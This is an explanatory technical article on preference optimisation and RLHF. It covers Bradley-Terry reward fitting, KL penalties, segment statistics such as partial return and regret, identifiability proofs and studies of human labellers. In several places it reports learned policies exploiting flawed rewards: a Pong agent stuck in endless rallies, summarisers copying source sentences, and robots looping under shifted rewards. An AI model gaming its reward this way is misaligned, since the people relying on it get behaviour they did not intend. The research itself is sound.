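# Matching human preference labels to the reward objective in preference optimisation

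## What a preference label is and what training assumes about it

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a computer system from comparisons. A person picks the better of two samples of the system's behaviour, and training then makes behaviour like the preferred sample more likely. Developers use it when people can recognise success but nobody can write a formula for it, as with a clear summary, a tactful answer or a simulated robot's backflip. It has been a standard stage in building chatbots since OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022.

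A *preference label* records a person's judgement that A is better than B, that B is better than A, or that the two are equal. Training on these labels works as intended only if the quantity people judged is also the one the mathematics assumes they judged and the one the training maximises, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), scaling up a basic approach that they credit to earlier work by Riad Akrour and others. Their neural networks learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. People taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of their time.

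### States, rewards and returns

A delivery robot stands in a corridor, three cells from a door. The cell it stands in is the *state*, and a step left or right is an *action*. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the door adds 10; these points are *rewards*. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The *return* is the total reward from now until the run ends, so walking straight to the door gives −1, −1 and then −1 + 10 = 9, a return of 7. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the best policy, the starting cell has a value of 7 and the next cell towards the door has a value of 8. A *discount factor* below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, the same walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39.

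In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the points. In RLHF nobody does, and the procedure has to infer them from labels.

The same reinforcement learning terms apply to a chatbot in a simpler form. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treat a customer's prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. The episode ends after a single reward, so the return equals the reward and the discount factor has no effect.

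### From a choice to a score

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each clip one to two seconds long, and asked them to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A typical pair took the contractors three to five seconds. For each pair, the database stored the two clips, called *segments* of behaviour, and a pair of weights μ, which was (1, 0) if the first clip won, (0, 1) if the second won, and (½, ½) for a tie. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

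For chatbots, the segment is usually one whole answer, but the labelling format varies. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work on Claude that made labellers favour one answer, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. He adds that most teams reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

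A *preference model* connects these choices to an underlying reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of behaviour A, $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a video clip, Christiano and colleagues took the score to be the sum of the rewards at each step. They compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

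Fitting the reward means choosing $r$ so that the labels people actually gave come out as likely as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\mu_1 \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_2 \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

The table works this out for a single pair in which the current reward function puts A ahead of B, with natural logarithms.

| Reward gap, A over B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the labeller picks A | Loss if the labeller picks B |
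|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A label that agrees with a confident prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, while one that contradicts it adds more than the predicted reward gap between the two responses. Over many labels on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted frequency equals the observed one. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, for example, the fitted gap is about 1.

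The size of a reward difference depends on how much labellers disagree. If every labeller picked A, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this with regularisation, and also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps any prediction at 95%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would side with the majority about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a typical reward gap of roughly 1.6.

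The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Because the labels cannot determine the zero point, Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

### From a score to a trained policy

The fitted function is a *reward model*. The next stage trains the policy to produce behaviour that scores well on it, under a penalty for straying from the model that training started from, the *reference policy*. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the objective is

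$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take an answer with reward 2 that the reference policy gives 10% of the time and the new policy gives 40% of the time. The log ratio is 1.39, so with β = 0.5 the answer counts for 2 − 0.69 = 1.31.

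Fitting the reward model and this second stage together make up *two-stage RLHF*. (Direct methods such as DPO train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.) The 2017 recipe had no KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied one to reward models learned from human comparisons of text, partly to keep some variety in the output and to hold the policy within the range where the reward model is still valid. The penalty also helped define the goal in the paper's tasks, since labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

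The objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out in a survey of these methods:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often and the reward gap is 1, meaning that 73% of labellers prefer A. With β = 1, the best policy also gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 over 99.99% of the time. A small β therefore makes the policy almost always give an answer that only a moderate majority of labellers preferred. This is fine if the majority was answering the right question, but if it was not, the optimiser enlarges the error by the same factor.

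### Four matches

The loss will fit a reward function to any set of labels, whatever the labellers meant by them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the loss is not fully specified until somebody chooses a preference model. The trained policy will be the one people wanted only if four things match.

Developers need to ask labellers to judge the quality they want the policy to learn. A labeller told to put helpfulness first will favour the fuller answer to a dangerous request, and the policy will learn to give it. Ouyang and colleagues knew their work had this kind of mismatch. They had labellers put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A mismatch can also arise when the instructions leave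 something out. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying, and the resulting policies were "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source text.

A preference model also assumes that labellers compare a particular property of the two segments, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the *segment statistic*, and this must match the property they actually compared. The corridor robot loses 2 points whether it takes two steps towards the door or two steps away from it. A model based on partial return, the sum of rewards within the segment, therefore predicts that labellers are equally likely to choose either segment, though most people would pick the one where the robot heads for the door. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a pair of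 this kind to argue that regret, the shortfall from the best decisions, is the better assumption. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the rival assumptions are largely equivalent for a chatbot judged on single answers, so choosing the right statistic matters most in tasks with several steps.

Then there is the use to which training puts the fitted function. The preference models that Knox and colleagues compare share one form,

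$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} g_t - \sum_{t \in B} g_t\Big)$$

and differ only in whether $g$ stands for the reward of a step or for its optimal advantage, the amount of expected return that the step loses compared with the best available one. In the corridor every ordinary step has a reward of −1, but a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, one point for the wasted step and one for the walk back. An advantage has already counted the future, so the right way to use it is to take the highest-scoring action in each state; an algorithm that adds it up along the path as if it were a reward is using it for something it does not measure. The loss is the same in either case and gives no warning.

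Finally, the labelled behaviour has to cover what the optimiser will later produce. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder effect on summaries of Reddit posts, where labellers preferred a policy whose reward model had kept receiving fresh labels over one trained only on early labels 71% of the time. On style tasks, fresh labels made no visible difference, perhaps because those tasks need so little data. Raheja and Pochhi express coverage as the policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the probability that the same answer appears in the labelled data. Where this ratio is very large, the reward model's scores are unreliable.

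### Random noise and a mismatch of meaning

Labellers get tired, misread and press the wrong key. If such errors are independent and favour neither side, a larger dataset compensates for them. For the pair where 73% of people prefer A, the standard error of the estimated share is about 4 percentage points with a hundred labels and less than half a point with ten thousand. Even if coin tosses replaced a quarter of the labels, A would still win 67% of the time. The order of the two answers would stay the same, but the fitted reward gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.7. This has much the same effect on the policy as a somewhat heavier KL penalty.

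Now suppose labellers were asked which answer is more accurate but couldn't check, so they went by tone. Say 60% of them choose the confident answer, which is wrong. Increasing the number of labels from a hundred to ten thousand removes the remaining doubt about which answer the majority prefers, and the reward model learns more precisely to prefer the wrong one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction formally in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Errors centred on a stable target average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains in the reward, even when each rater works independently. They suggest that the strain of annotation work could cause such a shift, but they have not yet tested this.

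Experiments support the tolerance for random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels and scored on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. With 25% of the labels randomised, the score was 0.804, close to the result with clean labels. With half of them randomised it was 0.757, and with all of them 0.532, barely above chance. In the same experiments, systematic errors in how raters used the grading scale did almost no harm. A systematic error matters when it changes which answer wins, and these errors probably left most of the winners unchanged, so the result fits the distinction between random and systematic errors.

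Artificial noise of this sort is easier to handle than real labelling errors, however. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in preference data cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. More labels still help on those prompts, but the fitted gaps shrink unevenly, and training moves the policy least where people found the choice hard. Labels can also come from a language model instead of a person. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts any difference between the model's labelling probabilities and the human ones as bias, and labelling more pairs with the same model does not reduce it.

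Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that averaging disagreeing labels recovers the signal only if labellers share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and face a question that captures those views without distortion. They think many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, meet these conditions, but judgements of harm and other contested values often do not. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Balanced noise would rarely flip a clear majority, so the inconsistent labellers seem to have leaned in one direction. The flips do not show which set of verdicts was right.

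Consistency checks of this kind also miss consistent misreadings of the question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. A labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", gives the same answer every time and passes. Agreement between labellers doesn't rule this out either, since a whole team can share one misreading. Comparing labellers with the people who wrote the question is more informative. In Ziegler and colleagues' four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Carelessness could account for some of that drop and a different reading of the task for the rest, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a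 policy with the same pool of labellers who had trained it, because a good result would show only that the policy had learned to satisfy those labellers.

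## Choosing what the reward measures in tasks of several steps

A labeller can understand the question and still compare a different property of two segments from the one the preference model assumes. For tasks of several steps, such as controlling a robot or playing a game, researchers have proposed at least four properties that labellers might compare. If labellers compare some of these properties, there are tasks in which no number of labels is enough to find the best behaviour.

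### Four segment statistics

A segment of $T$ steps starts in state $s_0$, has rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$ and ends in state $s_T$. The value of a state $s$ under the best policy is $V^*(s)$, and the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is $Q^*(s,a)$.

*Partial return*, which most methods assume, counts only the rewards inside the segment:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

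*Change in expected return* also gives credit for ending in a better position than the starting one:

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) gave a simulated labeller an early version of this statistic, which took state values from a safe policy the labeller already knew instead of from the best policy.

*Regret* adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available:

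$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Each term in a segment's regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. A segment made up of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and any other segment has a positive regret. Under the preference model, the segment with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. Knox and colleagues proposed this model as a replacement for partial return.

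*Bootstrapped return* adds an estimate of the future to the rewards and leaves out the starting state:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

The $V$ has no star because it stands for the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) developed this version in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Knox and colleagues had briefly tried a version that used the optimal values.

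The corridor robot shows how the four differ. It starts in a cell worth 7. Two steps towards the door take it to a cell worth 9, and two steps away take it to a cell worth 5.

| Statistic | Two steps towards the door | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Change in expected return | −2 + 9 − 7 = 0 | −2 + 5 − 7 = −4 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct estimates | −2 + 9 = 7 | −2 + 5 = 3 |

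The segments differ by 4 on every statistic except partial return, so about 98% of labellers should choose the one that heads for the door.

Partial return can also favour the wrong segment. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clip, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The models also make different predictions in chess, Go and football, where nothing is scored for long stretches, and in any task whose aim is to finish quickly.

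### When the statistics agree

If actions have certain results, the expected return of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state. Substituting this into the formula for regret gives

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})\big] = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V^*(s_T)$$

The value of each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For the two steps away from the door, the sum is (7 + 1 − 6) + (6 + 1 − 5) = 4, where the two 6s cancel. The sum equals the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so the two measures make identical predictions in a task without chance.

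The choice of segments can remove other differences between the statistics. If both segments start in the same state, the starting value cancels from the comparison, and bootstrapped return with correct estimates gives the same prediction as regret. If both also end in the same state, or both finish the task, the end values cancel as well, and partial return gives the same prediction too. The choice of statistic therefore matters little for a chatbot answering a single prompt, because both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode. In a longer conversation, different answers can lead the user in different directions, so the end values may not cancel.

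Regret and change in expected return differ when outcomes depend on chance. The change in expected return includes good and bad luck, while regret measures an action by its average result.

### A gamble

Suppose a robot must choose once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives either +11 or −10 with equal chance. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If the higher reward were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the robot should choose the safe action.

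Knox and colleagues use this gamble to compare labels on outcomes with labels on decisions. People who judge outcomes will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Their ranking is therefore the same in two tasks that call for opposite actions. Ranking the segments by change in expected return gives the same order, because all three start in the same state.

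People who judge decisions give different labels in the two tasks:

| Segment | Regret if the win pays 11 | Regret if the win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, wins | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loses | 0 | 0.5 |

With a win of 11 they prefer the risky action even when it loses, and with a win of 9 they prefer the safe action even when the risky one wins. These labels reflect what the robot should have done given what it could know, and they identify the right action in both tasks.

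Labellers' errors can partly make up for the limits of labels on outcomes, because under the Bradley-Terry model the rate of disagreement indicates the size of the gap between two outcomes. Suppose labellers are noisy enough that 10 points correspond to a score difference of 1. They then prefer the safe result to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe result 75% of the time if the win pays 11, and 71% of the time if it pays 9. The gamble is worth taking exactly when labellers prefer the win to the safe result more often than they prefer the safe result to the loss.

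This is a fragile way to learn the answer. Telling 75% from 73% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 4,000 labels on each pair. If labellers were more careful, with 1 point corresponding to a score difference of 1, they would choose the safe result over a win of 11 only about once in 60,000 comparisons. The calculation also assumes that errors follow the logistic curve exactly, and real errors may not. Knox and colleagues regard relying on errors of one particular shape as a crutch.

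One test used simulated labels in small grid worlds, ten for each setting, where a safe exit gave a reward of 50 and risky exits gave one of two rewards with equal chance. The regret model learned from labels based on regret, and the partial return model from labels based on partial return. The regret model produced near-optimal policies every time. Where the risky exits gave +1,000 or −50, the partial return model failed in all ten worlds, with or without noise in the labels. Where they gave +100 or −1,000, it failed in all ten without noise and in none with noise.

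None of this establishes which kind of judgement people make. Many would call a winning lottery ticket a good purchase. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how the developer trains them and words the question.

### Identifiability

The gamble is one case of the more general question of whether preference labels are enough to determine the optimal policies. Suppose a preference model describes labellers perfectly, and they label every possible pair of segments of a given length an unlimited number of times. The model is *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits those labels has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function. It does not have to recover the true rewards, since different reward functions can have the same optimal policies.

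Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in any task with finitely many states and actions. With unlimited labels, the fitted reward function must reproduce the true preference probabilities, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward function. A segment has the minimum regret, 0, only if every action in it is optimal. The top-ranked segments are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Since the true and fitted functions have the same top-ranked segments, they have the same optimal policies.

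The argument uses only the ranking of the segments. It holds for labellers who never make mistakes, and for noisy ones as long as they prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time. It fails for partial return because the segments with the highest partial return may contain poor decisions, as in the example of the car heading for the wall.

Knox and colleagues give three situations in which partial return is not identifiable.

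**Labels without noise.** The failure in the gamble example can also occur without chance. Suppose a robot can leave a room directly, for a reward of −3, or take a detour of two steps with equal rewards, and labellers compare single steps without error. If each detour step has a reward of −1, the detour is better, with a total of −2. If each has a reward of −2, the detour totals −4 and the robot should leave directly. In both cases, labellers prefer either detour step to the direct exit and rank the two detour steps as equal, so the labels are the same even though the best route differs. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for segments of any fixed length.

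**Episodes of varying length.** As with scores for whole answers, adding the same amount to the reward of every step does not change the difference in reward between two segments of equal length, so labels comparing them cannot reveal the shift. But if episodes can end at different times, the shift may change which policy is best.

Frye and Feige illustrate this with a grid world in which a box stands between an agent and its goal. On the quick route, the agent pushes the box permanently into a corner; the longer route avoids this. One reward function that fits the labels gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 for anything else. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives another function that fits the labels equally well.

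| Route | Steps | Total reward | Total after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 | 1 | 1 − 7 = −6 |
| Unsafe | 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The shift reverses the original order, so the unsafe route now scores higher than the safe one. Subtracting any amount greater than half a point per step has the same effect. Adding points can cause a different failure. If 2 is added to every step in the corridor, the robot gains a point for each ordinary step instead of losing one, so it does best by never reaching the door.

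Developers often settle this by fixing the average reward or making every episode the same length. Frye and Feige object that the average would need tuning again for each new task, and that searching for a safe setting means trying unsafe ones. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the reward to 0 after an episode ends and including segments that end early. Labellers can then compare a segment that stops after one step with one that continues for three, and their labels show whether the extra steps are worth having. This assumes that labellers place no value on the time after an episode ends, which may be false if finishing frees the robot for another job.

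This problem does not arise under the regret model. A shift large enough to change the best actions also changes the regret of the segments, and therefore the labels the model predicts, so the shifted function no longer fits the human labels.

**One-step segments with an unknown discount factor.** Suppose a robot can take 5 points now, or take nothing now and 8 points at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth 4 and the robot should take the 5. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 7.2 and the robot should wait. Discounting starts with the second step, so the partial return of a one-step segment is its reward. Labellers who compare single steps by reward therefore give the same labels in both cases. Labels based on regret change with the discount factor, because waiting has a regret of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

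Chatbots usually learn from one-step segments. In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox points out that training a chatbot to maximise the score of each answer separately amounts to using a discount factor of 0 for the rest of the conversation. Under the partial return model, this choice is arbitrary because the labels fit any other discount factor equally well.

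### What people compared in a delivery game

Identifiability concerns labels that follow a preference model exactly. To find out which model is closer to human judgement, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move lost them 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The instructions presented the points as dollars, and participants practised driving the van.

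Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers tested whether participants had understood the game and removed 58 of the 143 for low scores. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each statistic for every clip and see how well it predicted the labels. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the end state.

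| Preference model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, 50% for every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Weights fitted to the labels | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Regret predicted the labels better than partial return, though both left much unexplained. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the observed label a typical probability of about 57%, and partial return's loss of 0.62 to 54%. In the first round of data collection, the researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagreed on them, so the gap would probably be smaller for clips picked at random.

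The fitted weights are more informative than the ranking. People gave the end state almost as much weight as the rewards within the clip, which is strong evidence against partial return. They gave the starting state only about half the weight that regret gives it, roughly midway between regret and a bootstrapped return based on optimal values, which gives it no weight. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the predictions.

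Predicting labels better is useful only if it leads to better policies. Knox and colleagues split the data into parts of different sizes, learned a reward function from each and tested the resulting policy against the true rewards. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. With about 180 labels or more, both models always reached near-optimal performance, although the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher.

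The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. With the 1,437 labels from the first round, its policy scored −12.7, where 0 is a policy that moves at random and 1 is the best possible, while the regret model's scored 0.999. The first round had no clips that ended early, so the labels could not determine the constant added to every move. When the researchers removed only the early-ending clips from the full dataset, the partial return model fell back to −12.7. The shift problem therefore occurred with human labels, and a modest change to the set of clips was enough to fix it.

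Simulations suggest that longer clips help too. When each model learned from error-free labels it had generated itself, the regret model did better for clips of up to six moves, but the two models were about equal for clips of 20 moves. A longer clip shows more of the consequences of each action, so the labeller has less to anticipate.

The study covers one small task, and the researchers taught the labellers its reward function. People judging a real product have no stated reward function to learn. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision. The game tested this to some extent, since it was designed to make bad moves obvious and the best move hard to work out, but the comprehension filter kept the people most likely to meet the assumption. In simulations where the learner assumed the wrong statistic, applying the regret model to partial-return labels did worse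 than applying the partial-return model to regret labels, so a developer who adopts regret has more to lose if labellers judge in another way.

Regret is also harder to compute than partial return, which is a simple sum. It depends on the best possible policy, which changes whenever the learner adjusts the reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using policies prepared in advance for 70 random reward functions, and their reward had only six features. Training was slower than with partial return, and the loss was unstable. They left larger tasks with neural networks to later work.

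### When labellers are wrong about the task

The regret model assumes that labellers know how the task works. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which a labeller doesn't. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left, which leads to a dead end, and the other shows two steps along the ordinary route. A labeller who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the step to the left as a shortcut.

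If the labeller prefers moving left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, a learner that assumes regret and uses a correct model of the grid can fit this preference only by assigning a large reward to the left edge. It therefore learns to send the robot there, which is not what the labeller wanted.

Bootstrapped return separates the reward from the labeller's beliefs about the grid. The learner fits a reward function and a separate value function to the same labels, and the value function doesn't have to be consistent with the reward or with the real grid. Because the labeller believes in the shortcut, the value function assigns a high value to the left edge, while the reward function still places the reward at the treasure. The learner then discards the value function and plans with the reward function and the true layout.

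Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions and a technical condition. The first assumption is that the labeller's preferences over complete futures correspond to some reward function. The second is that the labeller prefers one segment to another exactly when they imagine it leading to the better future, even if they are mistaken about the task or about what the robot will do next. The technical condition is that the labeller expects any segment's influence to fade in the long run, which seems a poor fit for irreversible damage such as the box in the corner.

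They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated labellers, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The two gave different labels, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 labels to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people. Learning slowed further when expectations about the future carried more weight in the labels. Showing pairs of clips that end in the same state sped it up, because the labeller's expectations then cancel out. Developers who can choose which clips to show could use such pairs with any of the preference models that include an end value.

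Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when labellers compare one statistic and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited labels lead to a reward function that matches the labeller's goals.

| Labellers compare | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
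| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption here because it includes partial return as the special case in which every end value is 0. The "yes" for partial return is consistent with the three failures described by Knox and colleagues because the settings differ. Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that run for ever, where adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, and they fix in advance how much future rewards count. They also allow labels on segments of every length, including long ones with different proportions of wins and losses, so the labels show how large a win is compared with a loss.

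The third row matters most in practice. If people judge decisions by regret and misunderstand the task, none of the three assumptions recovers their goals. The delivery game suggests that people give the starting state some weight, as regret requires. Marklund and Van Roy propose to fix this in tasks without chance by adding a separate term for the starting state to the bootstrapped return. Such a model could cover the intermediate weights that Knox and colleagues found.

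Their argument influenced *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which adopts bootstrapped return as its model of how people choose between segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work with partial return, regret and change in expected return, and leave bootstrapped return to future research.

*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between partial return and regret. Its statistic includes a form of the $Q$ function, so unlike partial return, it accounts for what an action leads to. The paper objects that regret assumes labellers know how every action changes the state of the task. It argues that they may need to know only a small part of this, which they can learn from the clips and extrapolate. This is plausible for a van on a grid, where a few clips show most of what can happen, but less so for tasks in which the consequences come long after the clip ends.

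## What a reward model learns when the labels meant something else

Most methods for learning from preferences assume that people judge segments by partial return, but the delivery game suggests that people use something closer to regret. When an algorithm that assumes partial return is trained on regret labels, its output isn't a reward function, although the developer will treat it as one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what the algorithm learns instead, and how much harm the mistake does, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

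### The fitted function is an advantage

The two preference models differ only in whether $g$, the score of each step, represents that step's reward or its optimal advantage. Fitting adjusts $g$ until the predicted frequencies match the labels, whichever one the developer thinks $g$ represents.

In the corridor, every step has a true reward of −1, so summed reward predicts that preferences will split evenly between two steps towards the door and two steps away. Labellers who judge by regret prefer the steps towards the door about 98% of the time, because the optimal advantage is 0 for each step towards the door and −2 for each step away.

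The same holds in any task. If the labels follow the regret model, setting $g$ to the optimal advantage reproduces every label probability exactly, and no other function has a lower expected loss. With a limited number of labels, the algorithm finds an approximation. As with partial return, the labels do not determine a constant added to every step.

Developers usually treat the fitted function as a reward and train a policy to maximise the total reward. The alternative is to act greedily, taking the highest-scoring action in each state with no further training.

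### Why an exact advantage is harmless as a reward

If the estimate is perfect, the best action in every state has a score of 0 and every other action has a score below 0. The highest possible return, which is the total of these scores, is therefore 0 from every state, and a policy achieves it by always taking the best action.

The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With the advantage $A^*$ as the reward, this is

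$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The best action under the new reward is thus the one with the highest advantage, which is also the best action in the original task. The two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

The discount factor used in training has no effect because it multiplies 0. For example, the robot can take 5 points now or wait one step for 8. If the labellers count the later points at 0.9 of their value, waiting has an advantage of 0 and taking the 5 has an advantage of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. An algorithm that maximises these advantages will wait, whatever discount factor the developer chooses. If it used the actual rewards (5 for taking the points now, 0 for waiting and 8 one step later), it would wait only if the developer set the discount factor above 0.625. The labellers' own discounting still matters in the regret case,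 because the advantages depend on it.

An exact advantage even makes learning easier. Under the original reward, the corridor robot loses a point for every step and must reach the door to learn which direction was right. Under the advantage, it loses 2 points immediately for a wrong step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a programmer can add certain bonuses to a reward without changing the best policy. They identified one bonus, based on the optimal state values, as especially helpful. Knox and colleagues show that adding this bonus turns the reward into the optimal advantage.

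They tested the effect in 100 simulated grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of actions by trial and error. The algorithm learned faster from an advantage function estimated from 100,000 error-free labels than from the true reward. In the conference version of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) add that always taking the action with the highest estimated advantage did better still. Reinforcement learning therefore used computation and trial runs to recover a policy that the developer could have taken directly from the estimate.

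### How errors create loops

The proof requires the best score in every state to be exactly 0. An estimate from real data won't meet this condition, if only because the labels don't determine the constant.

Suppose the algorithm adds 1.5 to every step in the corridor. A step towards the door now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping away and back earns 1 point and returns the robot to where it was, so a robot that maximises its total will pace up and down for ever. If the constant is 0.5, the same detour loses 1 point and the robot goes to the door. The greedy policy goes to the door with either constant, because the constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

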